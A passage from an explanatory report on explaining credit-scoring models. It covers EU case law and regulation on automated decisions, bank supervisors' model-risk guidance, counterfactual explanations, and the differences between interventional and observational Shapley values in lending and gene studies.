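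CK therefore won her right to an explanation, but the ruling did not adopt the expert's list. The list included a value for each factor, fixed within stated intervals, which describes a points scorecard. Boosted trees have no such values, because the effect of one factor can depend on all the others. If the CJEU had made the list compulsory, it would in effect have ruled out models with interactions for automated credit decisions.

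The Court of Justice suggested a kind of explanation that works with any model. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The ruling permits this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, but does not require it. It is less clear whether a counterfactual is enough by itself, because the applicant must also learn which data the company used and what principles it applied.

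CK can use her ordinary right to see her data to check that they are correct, but the ruling does not guarantee her the means to check the calculation. However, if the "equal weighting" account gave one result and the assessment sent to the operator gave another, the agency has to explain the difference. "We gave your data equal weight" is easy to understand, but it is useless as an explanation if a different calculation determined the outcome.

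### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule, because the right of access must be weighed against the company's interest in secrecy in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

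The company thus loses the power to judge its own claim to secrecy. The applicant may still never see the formula, and under this ruling she does not necessarily need it. Counterfactuals help here too, since one changed input and its result reveal little about the rest of a model. (A rival who collected thousands of them could learn much more.)

### When the score is itself the decision

The credit agency had to provide an explanation, even though it was the phone operator that refused CK, because of an earlier CJEU case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known by the name of the German credit agency SCHUFA. A German bank had refused OQ a loan because of a SCHUFA score, as the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the duty to explain would fall on a bank that might not know how the score was calculated, while SCHUFA, which did know, could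 say it had made no decision.

The court closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*. The court also read article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out.

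Whether a lender draws strongly on a score is a question of fact. A loan officer who also studies payslips, and sometimes lends despite a bad score, is probably making the decision herself. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether the score had determined OQ's refusal and, if so, whether an exception to the prohibition applied. The CJEU also left open what an explanation must contain. It asked the Vienna court whether the SCHUFA ruling had settled CK's case, and the Vienna court replied that it had not.

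Placing the duty on the agency has a practical drawback. The agency can calculate what CK's score would have been with different data, but the operator sets the minimum score it will accept. Unless they share that information, neither can tell her what would have got her the contract.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Two newer laws add to the GDPR. The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, though not mortgages. Under its article 18, if a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask for a review. "Involves" is broader than the GDPR's "based solely on", so these rights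 apply even if an employee approves what the computer proposes. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because it does not treat an ordinary pay-as-you-use service contract as credit.

Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except to detect fraud. Article 13 requires the company that supplies the system to provide instructions and to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under the European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the applicant can obtain from the lender "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a person made the decision, as long as it was based on the system's output. *Zwischen Innovation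 und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) describes it as the only right that the Act gives to affected people. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, articles 15 and 22 | An explanation of solely automated decisions, with safeguards such as human review | In force since May 2018, not amended |
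| Consumer Credit Directive, article 18 | An explanation and review of assessments that involve automated processing | National laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, article 86 | An explanation from the lender of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but doubtful for existing systems |
| AI Act, article 13 | A transparent system and instructions for the lender | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |

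The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to delay the rules for classifying and building high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter and is not on the list of delayed provisions, so it formally took effect on the general date in August.

The right to an explanation in article 86 may have little effect yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the classification rules are among those postponed. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, the whole Act applies to the companies operating them only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a bank from article 86 for any credit model it puts into service before December 2027 and then leaves unchanged. Banks refit their models regularly, and it is uncertain when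 a refit counts as a significant change of design. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the final version is not due until August 2027.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to recast its prohibition as a list of cases in which companies may decide automatically. This would have let them rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise appeared to have dropped this change. The governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Two weeks earlier,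 Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. The German security consultancy usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). The existing article applies until then.

### An answer to one applicant

Suppose a woman in Vienna asks a bank for a loan of €5,000 and its computer refuses her without any human involvement. The bank's invented model starts at 100 points, and a higher score means a higher risk. It adds 40 points for an applicant who uses more than 80% of her card limits and also has a credit history of less than three years. A missed payment in the past year adds 15. The bank refuses anyone with 130 points or more. This applicant uses 92% of her limits, has a history of 20 months and missed one payment in June, so her score is 155. She asks for an explanation,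 and the bank could write:

> Our computer system refused your application on 1 December 2026, and no employee took part in the decision. The system estimates the risk that a loan will not be repaid, using the records of earlier borrowers. Your score was 155, and we refuse applications with a score of 130 or more. The system used these data about you: you were using 92% of your card limits, your credit history was 20 months long, and you missed a payment in June 2026. Most of the increase in your score came from the combination of high card use and a short credit history, neither of which would have raised it alone. The missed payment raised it by a smaller amount. If you had been using 80% of your limits or less, or if your history had been three years or longer, your score would have been 115 and we would have approved the loan. Without the missed payment, your score would have been 140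 and we would still have refused. These results assume that everything else stayed the same, and they do not guarantee a future loan. If any of the data are wrong, you can have them corrected. You can also give us your view, contest the decision and ask for an employee to review it.

No official form prescribes this text, but it explains the data, the procedure, the result and the principles behind it in words she can follow, as the CJEU asked. The third paragraph is the counterfactual part. She can see from it that disputing the missed payment alone would be pointless, but that an error in the record of her card limits would be worth pursuing.

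Shapley values would have misled her on this point because they split the 40 points evenly. Subtracting the 20 points assigned to card use would leave her at 135, which is still a refusal, even though lower card use would have got her the loan.

A counterfactual can be defined for any model. If *x* is her data, *f* the model and *t* the cut-off, she was refused because *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*, and a counterfactual is other data *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) < *t*. The bank usually looks for an *x′* close to *x*. But there is no natural way to compare 12 percentage points of card use with 16 months of credit history, so someone at the bank has to decide which changes count as small, or report several counterfactuals.

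The bank should also report changes that the applicant could not make, because the explanation is meant to let her contest the decision and these may be what she most needs to know about. She has a much better case if she would have been approved with a different date of birth or address than if she had merely overused her credit cards.

### Whether boosted trees could supply the answer

The bank can write the third paragraph of the letter however complex its model is. To find out what would have happened with lower card use, it changes that input and runs the model again. The result is exact because it comes from the model that made the decision, not an approximation of it.

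With trees, the bank can even state a whole range. Each split in a tree tests whether a feature is above or below a threshold, so the score stays constant between thresholds. If all the trees together use 120 different thresholds for card use, then 121 runs, one for each interval, give every score she could have received by changing card use alone. The bank can then write "80% or less", knowing that any lower figure would also work. If the trees also use 36 thresholds for the length of her history, testing every combination of the two features takes 121 × 37 = 4,477 runs, which is trivial for a computer.

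Deciding what else to change is difficult. A large credit model may include today's card use, the six-month average and total card debt as separate features. Lowering only the first may produce a combination of values that no real customer has. The bank should instead change the underlying records and recalculate every feature from them, which is more work but still possible.

For some applicants, as in the US tests by Blattner and colleagues, a few changes to their data would not have reversed the refusal. The bank can tell such an applicant that she would have been refused even with lower card use and no missed payment. This answers the question about changed data but gives her little to contest, so she has to rely more on the bank's account of the model's principles.

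The main weakness of boosted trees is that they make that account hard to write. A sentence like "Neither would have raised it alone" is easy to write about an invented rule with three features, but with hundreds of features and thousands of trees, the bank has to group the features, measure which groups mattered and describe their effects in a few sentences. It can check a statement about this applicant by rerunning the model. A general statement such as "higher card use increases the score" could be false for other applicants unless the bank has constrained the model to make it true. A linear model fitted to the trees' outputs would be easier to describe, but its principles are not the ones "actually applied".

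### Interpretable models or an intelligible account

On a strict reading of these rules, lenders can safely use only interpretable models for automated decisions. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) summarises CK's case as imposing a duty to provide detailed information on the data and formulas. If lenders must give applicants a formula they can understand, the formula has to be simple. The requirement to explain the principles actually applied also favours interpretable models, especially for anyone who accepts Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations. Compliance is also easier to prove with a scorecard, because the lender can show a court the sum, while a bank using boosted trees has to persuade the court that its summary of the model is fair.

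The text of the ruling better supports a more modest requirement, that companies give an intelligible and accurate account of the procedure. The CJEU quoted official guidance that a company need not disclose the full algorithm, and it rejected a complex formula as an explanation. By forbidding companies to use complexity as an excuse, the court also assumed that some would use complex models. Article 13 of the AI Act likewise requires a system whose output the lender can interpret, but it does not require a calculation that a person can follow from start to finish.

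The second reading is more convincing, though the requirements "concise" and "actually applied" conflict. Any short account of thousands of trees leaves things out, and no ruling yet establishes how much a lender may omit before the account stops describing the procedure. This is hardly a concern for a lender that uses a scorecard, but one that uses boosted trees must be able to justify what it left out. If it can't, the law doesn't exempt it for having chosen a more accurate model.

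## A bank's own risk model: explaining it to the supervisor

A bank can accurately explain a bad model to an applicant. If the model adds 40 points for high card use combined with a short credit history, the bank can truthfully tell her so, whether or not borrowers like her default more often than others. The bank's supervisor wants to know whether such borrowers do default more often, whether the pattern would hold in a recession, and whether anyone at the bank would notice if it stopped holding. These questions are about the whole model, so answering them requires different material. The CJEU did not accept a complex formula as an explanation for CK, but a supervisor's experts can use the formula, along with the code and the data.

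Someone who has a full copy of a complex model, such as one made of several thousand decision trees, can reproduce any score and still not know what the model has learned about card use. Supervisors therefore rely heavily on tests, and they expect the bank's own staff to run most of them.

From 2011 to 2026, the main US text on this was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means that objective, informed people can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need a reason to criticise the model, the competence to do it and enough influence to be heard. A bank can arrange the incentives and the influence through pay and reporting lines. Competence is harder to arrange for a non-linear model,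 because reviewers may be unable to find the assumptions they need to challenge.

### What each stage shows about a non-linear model

During development, the bank's modellers document the model's purpose, method and data, and compare the model with alternatives. They run it on a wide range of inputs, including extreme values, to find out where it becomes unreliable. They can defend every weight in a scorecard. With boosted trees, the program sets the thresholds and combinations, so the modellers can defend their data, features and settings but have to find out afterwards which thresholds and combinations it set.

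Before the bank uses the model, people with no stake in it validate it. One of their tools is sensitivity analysis, in which they change the inputs slightly and watch the output. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised varying several inputs at once, because this can expose unexpected interactions. Under the 40-point rule, for example, validators who gave a borrower one of the two marks at a time would see no change in her score. A model with 652 features, like the largest in the tests by Blattner and colleagues, has 212,226 pairs to try, and some interactions involve three or more features.

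Plots can narrow the search for interactions. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) mention one kind in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). This plot has a separate curve for each borrower, showing how the borrower's prediction changes as one feature varies. For card use, the curve would be flat for every borrower with a long history and jump by 40 for every borrower with a short one. Curves that are not parallel indicate an interaction, but a single curve averaged over all borrowers would hide it. If half of them had short histories, that curve would jump by 20, although no borrower's own curve does.

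Validators also compare the model's forecasts with what borrowers later did, in a period that the developers did not use. This is called back-testing, and it can miss a serious fault. Take the population used earlier to illustrate AUC, with the four kinds of borrower equally common, and suppose the bank uses the closest linear model:

| Card use | Credit history | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate |
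|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 0% | 10% |
| High | Long | 20% | 10% |
| Low | Short | 20% | 10% |
| High | Short | 40% | 50% |

The model forecasts an average default rate of 20%, and 20% of borrowers default. Its forecasts also match the actual rates when the validators split the borrowers by card use, at 10% for low users and 30% for high users. Splitting them by length of history gives the same result. The errors show up only when the validators split by both features at once. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to work out whether errors like these came from missing factors, from wrong assumptions about linearity or interactions, or from chance. Here the model is simple enough for anyone to read, and the cause is a missing interaction.

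Once the model is in use, bank staff check that the input data are still accurate, compare the results with those of other models, and track how often employees override the model's output. Frequent overrides suggest that something is wrong with the model.

Monitoring can catch errors that validation missed. Suppose the two marks start to occur together more often, so that 40% of borrowers have both, 40% have neither, and 10% have each mark alone. Half of all borrowers still have high card use and half still have a short history, so a report on the individual features would show no change. The linear model still forecasts a default rate of 20%, but 26% of borrowers now default. A non-linear model that had learned the 40-point rule would have forecast the rise. Monitoring would reveal the linear model's error late, because a full test of a model that predicts default within two years needs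 two years of outcomes. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended early-warning measures for use in the meantime.

### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
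|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with unusually high model risk |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theory to turn data into estimates | Only complex methods, which leaves out simple arithmetic and rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them |
| Effect of complexity | Raises model risk | Raises a model's inherent risk |
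| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Generative and agentic AI | Written before banks used them | Excluded as "novel and rapidly evolving" |

The principles exclude generative and agentic AI but apply to other AI. They therefore still cover most credit models, including boosted trees and ordinary neural networks.

SR 26-2 mentions explaining a model only once, in a passage on judging whether its design is sound. The Federal Reserve says there that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. This suits boosted trees, which have no theory of borrowers to evaluate. But because of the "or", a bank could compare its model with another one and never explain either. The 2011 guidance warned that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank "a false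 degree of comfort", and two models trained on the same records may well share a fault.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew a 2021 examiners' handbook of the same name that addressed explainability more directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite that handbook for an expectation that SR 26-2 does not contain: when a model's soundness is hard to evaluate, someone must decide whether the model is explainable enough for its particular use.

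SR 26-2 is not binding either. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. A large American bank that cannot explain its credit model has therefore not breached the guidance, but it will have little to show an examiner if the model starts causing losses.

In April the OCC announced that the agencies would "in the near future" request information on how banks manage model risk and use AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have since issued the request.

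### The European Central Bank's conditions for machine learning

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the most significant banks in the euro area, and its guide covers a narrower class of models. Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital so that they can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more capital. With the ECB's permission, a bank can use an internal model to estimate the risk. If the model is overoptimistic, the bank makes loans it should have refused and holds too little capital to cover the losses.

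In its FAQ, the ECB (2025) describes the guide as its understanding of the EU's capital rules. The July 2025 revision added a section on machine learning at banks' request. An update in June 2026 only removed material on how much unused credit borrowers draw before defaulting, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*.

The ECB allows banks to use machine learning in their risk models under conditions summarised in *Argo* (2025), the magazine of the risk consultancy iason. The bank must show that the improvement in performance justifies any extra complexity, and it must have a clear economic rationale for the model's structure and inputs. If the model is hard to explain, the bank must use tools that measure how much each risk driver contributes, both overall and in individual cases, and record those tools' limitations.

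Validators must check the explanation tools at least once a year. SR 26-2 has no such requirement. The requirement is sensible, because a bank that relies on Shapley values to find faults in its model has to know when they are misleading. Validators must also examine how much the results depend on chance in training. The bank has to record the random seeds and, where it matters, the order of the training data, so that an independent expert could rebuild the same model. If two training runs on the same records produce equally accurate models that rank the risk drivers differently, neither ranking reliably shows why borrowers default.

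Some models keep adjusting to new data, so an explanation can go out of date without anyone deciding to change the model. A bank that uses such a model must justify its use, prevent material changes from taking effect automatically, and watch for small changes that add up to a material one. A bank's first switch from mainly traditional methods to mainly machine learning normally counts as a material change.

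The demands vary with the model's complexity and with the role that machine learning plays in it, as Management Solutions' *Revised guide to internal models (EGIM)* (2025) also notes, but the summaries describe no general waiver for models that a bank cannot explain. A bank that uses a neural network only to prepare data can expect lighter demands than one that uses it to calculate the risk of default. More complex models also need more frequent validation and closer auditing. Human judgement is one of the safeguards, but employees who override a model must first understand its risk drivers and consult suitable explanation tools. The ECB thus treats human oversight as dependent on an explanation, so a bank can't simply offer oversight instead.

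### A proposed exemption for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names and not for the BIS, would give banks more leeway. They reviewed six sets of guidelines from five countries and found that only a couple mention explainability explicitly. Most still require it implicitly, because directors must understand models and validators must judge whether the design is sound. A strict reading would make it hard to use deep neural networks for anything important. Complexity also raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings closer scrutiny, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest demands for explanation.

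Their proposal starts with a condition similar to the ECB's. A bank would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by showing how much better it performs across quite different scenarios. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls short of their standard of explanation by a limited amount, provided that its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". They should tolerate less of a shortfall for riskier uses.

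In return, the bank would accept safeguards. It would often test whether the model's results are stable, sometimes with outside help, monitor its output continuously, and strengthen data controls and human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" would halt the model in extreme situations. For the most consequential uses, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if a fault appeared.

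Models that determine a bank's capital are a harder case. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, for example, has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. For these models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest limiting complex models to certain types of risk and loan, or setting a stricter output floor. An output floor is a minimum amount of capital that applies whatever the model calculates, so it limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model. If the standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 80% of that, the bank must hold €80 million even if its model calculates €60 million.

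### Safeguards in place of understanding

Many supervisors have doubted that safeguards can do this job. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a black box gives no confidence in its estimates if the bank's own staff do not understand it well. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to treat a model bought from outside as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. Many institutions elsewhere could not meet that standard. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

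The case against safeguards is that they can miss faults or detect them too late. Monitoring finds a fault only after it has affected the results, when the bank has already made the loans. Stability tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. A circuit breaker needs a threshold, and a bank that does not know how its model could fail will struggle to set one. Lipton's pneumonia model would have passed most of these checks, yet someone who knew that it rated asthma as a sign of low risk could have seen the danger at once. Post hoc explanations might also have revealed the danger, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that these can be inaccurate, change drastically after a small change in the data, or be plausible but wrong.

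They reply that a ban would also do harm, because it would keep banks from using models that measure risk better, and better measurement also protects depositors and the financial system. Another reply is that a model can be understood and still be wrong. The linear model in the back-test had only three numbers, and it was wrong about every group of borrowers. Supervisors have also never relied on understanding alone. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that skilled modelling and thorough validation could not eliminate model risk, and they recommended limits on use, monitoring and cautious adjustments for models of every kind.

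How good these replies are depends on how quickly a model's mistakes become apparent. On small, short-term loans, a bank sees defaults within months and can withdraw a bad model before losing much, so an exemption with safeguards seems reasonable. On mortgages, a model could look excellent through ten good years and fail in the first recession, when the bank already holds a decade of loans approved using it. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for understanding a mortgage model. A capital floor is a better one because it works even if nobody foresees the fault.

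Banks can also avoid the choice by using the complex model only to check the simple one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that international guidance for insurance supervisors lists this option. In the back-test, boosted trees would have disagreed with the linear model about every group of borrowers, and a validator who looked into the disagreement could have found the missing combination. The bank could then add that combination to its scorecard and keep using a model that its staff and supervisor can read. This works well for one strong interaction, but if the trees' advantage comes from hundreds of weak ones, adding them all would make the scorecard as hard to follow as the trees.

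## A loan applicant and a leukaemia gene: one method, two purposes

Lenders compute Shapley values to find their reasons for refusing a loan, and scientists compute them, often with the same software, to learn what drives a disease. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025), SHAP is by far the most widely used explanation method in science. Chen and colleagues argue that the two purposes need different versions of the Shapley value. They tested two versions on loan records and on gene measurements from people with leukaemia.

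### Filling in the missing features

A Shapley value averages a feature's effect on the prediction over the orders in which the features could become known. Features that are still unknown need stand-in values. Baseline Shapley takes these from a single comparison case, while the versions that Chen and colleagues compare average over a population.

The interventional version keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the unknown ones from everybody, which breaks any link between the two. The observational version keeps the link by drawing the unknown features only from people who match the applicant on the known ones. Suppose the known feature is her age, 22. The interventional version then runs the model on 22-year-olds with credit histories from borrowers of every age, including impossible histories of 30 years, while the observational version uses only histories that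 22-year-olds have.

In symbols, let S be the set of known features, xₛ her values for them, Xᵣ the remaining features, f the model and E an average over the population. The output with only S known is:

Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

Observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at a point where all three features equal 1. The features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is therefore 0 and the output at this point is 6, so the Shapley values must sum to 6.

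The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3, because moving a feature from its mean of 0 to its actual value of 1 raises the output by the feature's weight, whatever else is known. For any linear model, the interventional value of feature *i* is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight, xᵢ its actual value and μᵢ its mean.

The observational values are the same if the features are independent. Now suppose x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8. Learning that x₂ is 1 then raises the best estimate of x₃ from 0 to 0.8, and vice versa. If x₂ becomes known before x₃, it adds 2 directly and another 3 × 0.8 by raising the estimate of x₃. Learning x₃ afterwards raises its estimate only from 0.8 to 1.

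| Order | Credit to x₂ | Credit to x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ before x₃ | 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| x₃ before x₂ | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Since x₁ is unrelated to the others, it still gets 1, and the three credits again add up to 6. A stronger correlation between x₂ and x₃ would bring their credits closer together, and each would get 2.5 at a correlation of 1.

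### Credit for a feature the model ignores

If x₂ had a weight of 0 in this model, its interventional value would be 0, but its observational value would be ½ × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2, because knowing x₂ helps predict x₃.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health records of 25,535 Americans. Their linear model for predicting death within five years did not use body mass index (BMI). The interventional version gave BMI no credit, while the observational version gave it some, and the other features correspondingly less, because BMI correlates with features in the model. In this model, higher blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk. That is little reason to think they lower actual risk, so the interventional values were not medical knowledge either.

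Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider it a mistake to give any credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In their example, a model outputs x₁, and a second feature x₂ always has the same value as x₁. Both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average, and the observational version gives each feature ¼, although the model never uses x₂. Janzing and colleagues point out that the inputs of a computer program cause its output, so one can change one input and keep the others fixed without knowing anything about causes in the outside world. The word "interventional" refers only to this kind of change.

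They also noticed that the inventors of SHAP had defined it by the observational formula and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. They thought the interventional formula was the correct one. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the observational formula for risk management, because the interventional one requires running the model on cases that never occur and can give implausibly large credits to highly correlated features. Chen and colleagues think each formula is right for some uses.

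### Ten changes to a loan application

For the lending case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from the peer-to-peer lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. Then they went down each ranking and changed up to ten features, one at a time, to their average values. The applicant's predicted log-odds of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. Some features were near the top of the observational ranking because they correlated with influential ones, and changing them had little effect on the output.

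The interventional version's win follows from the definitions. In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's interventional value. Setting features to their means in order of these values, largest first, therefore lowers the log-odds faster than any other order. The experiment does measure how much worse the observational ranking is.

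The experiment also did not test whether the rankings would be useful advice. The data include the applicant's age, which she cannot change to the average, and paying off a debt would change several features at once. But the interventional version is clearly the right one of the two for an adverse action notice, because an observational ranking could include a factor the lender never scored.

An examiner looking for hidden discrimination might want the observational version. If a lender leaves sex out of its model but uses features that correlate with sex, the interventional value of sex is zero by definition, while the observational value can reveal the indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues mention this use but add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find such proxies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses the distinction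 for auditing and computes both versions for four prediction tasks on US census data.

### Disputes over explaining the model

After choosing the interventional version, the lender must still decide what to report. A logistic regression can produce log-odds, a probability or a decision, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that the three can have different Shapley values and even different top features. For example, a lender might use two independent features, debt and recent inquiries, measured in units that count equally towards risk. Both have a mean of 0, but debt has a standard deviation of 2 and inquiries of 1. The lender refuses anyone whose total is 0 or more, which is half of all applicants.

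An applicant scores 0.9 for debt and 1 for inquiries. These are also her Shapley values for the log-odds, so inquiries rank first. For the refusal, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give 0.31 to debt and 0.19 to inquiries, so debt ranks first. Debt varies more, so knowing it leaves less doubt about the decision. Someone who knew only her debt would put the probability of refusal at 82%, while someone who knew only her inquiries would put it at 69%. Chen and colleagues used log-odds in their experiment, but an applicant wants the refusal explained.

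Researchers also disagree about which parts of a tree model should count in an explanation. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, argue that a feature deserves credit only if the trees checked it when making that person's prediction. The usual methods also average over branches that the person's data never reached. On gene data from breast cancer patients, TreeSHAP, the standard method for trees, identified one feature as the main driver of a patient's prediction, but the stricter rule gave that feature very little credit. Two other features had credits of opposite sign under the two methods. The stricter rule suits a person who asks how the model arrived at her result. If she asks what could have changed it, she may need to know about the branches her data didn't reach.

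Developers often go further and drop features whose SHAP values are close to zero for everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this can be unsafe. They built a model whose output varied with a feature even though that feature's interventional value was exactly zero for every case in the data. This is possible because the interventional version also runs the model on impossible cases, such as the 22-year-old with a 30-year history, and the model's behaviour there can cancel out its behaviour on real ones. Developers can avoid this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the values. If a feature's values then have an average size near zero, the feature has little influence on the model and the developer can drop it.

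Some critics reject Shapley values for explaining models altogether. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that they provide little information about non-additive models, even when all the features are independent, so that the two versions agree. For one such model, every feature gets an equal share of the output regardless of its value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) objects that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can receive more credit than a relevant one. Chen and colleagues' loan experiment does not address either objection, because it used an additive model and compared the two versions only with each other.

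### Forty genes among a thousand

For the biological case, Chen and colleagues randomly picked 40 of the 1,000 genes in their leukaemia data to be the causes of drug response. They simulated each patient's response by adding up the measured activity of those 40 genes and random noise. After fitting a Lasso to predict the response, they ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values over many samples. At each position in the ranked list, observational Shapley values had recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, and both did better than a random order.

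The observational version did better because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Suppose gene A causes the response and gene B is only correlated with A, at 0.9, but the Lasso keeps B with a weight of 1. For a patient with a value of 1 for both genes, the interventional version gives all the credit to B. The observational version gives 0.55 to B and 0.45 to A, so the true cause appears on the list.

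But if the Lasso keeps A, the observational version gives 0.45 to B, which does nothing. Spreading credit thus protects biologists when the Lasso keeps the wrong gene, but gives them some false leads when it keeps the right one. This can be worthwhile if the laboratory can afford the extra tests.

Biologists can also spread the credit by choosing a different model. The Elastic Net adds a second penalty to the Lasso's, which leads it to share weight among correlated genes. When Chen and colleagues used an Elastic Net, the interventional version recovered more of the 40 genes than it had with the Lasso, and did about as well as the observational version with the Lasso. Estimating the quantities needed for the observational values took six hours on a 2018 laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. This weakens the case for matching each purpose to its own version of the Shapley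 value, because the interventional version worked for both purposes once the model suited the data.

### Simulated genes and real ones

The simulated drug response was a plain sum, which a linear model can represent. The experiment therefore contained no genes that act only in combination, the way the two marks do in the 40-point credit rule. Chen and colleagues also assumed normally distributed features when they computed the observational values, and left non-linear models to future work.

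Their simulation had no hidden causes either, since only the 40 genes and noise affected the response. In real patients, the leukaemia subtype might affect both the activity of hundreds of genes and the response to the drug. All those genes could then receive observational credit, although changing any one of them might not help the patient.

The observational version is also only partly "true to the data", because it averages the output of the fitted model and so depends on the model as well as on the correlations in the data. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) makes the more general point that results of this kind replace the true relationship with a learned approximation. If the Lasso misses a causal gene and all the genes correlated with it, the observational version will give that gene little or no credit.

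The problem would remain even with a perfect model. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows this with an invented diabetes test. A patient's blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates she ate at breakfast, plus 40 if she has diabetes, plus noise. 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it. Yet the observational version gives a large breakfast a negative value, as if it protected against the disease.

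This is because a large breakfast can also explain a high glucose reading. Under their formula, someone with a reading of 135 has about a 66% chance of diabetes if their carbohydrate intake was 60, but only about 3% if it was 85. Carbohydrate intake is useful for diagnosis, but someone who read its Shapley value as a finding about diabetes would get the biology wrong.

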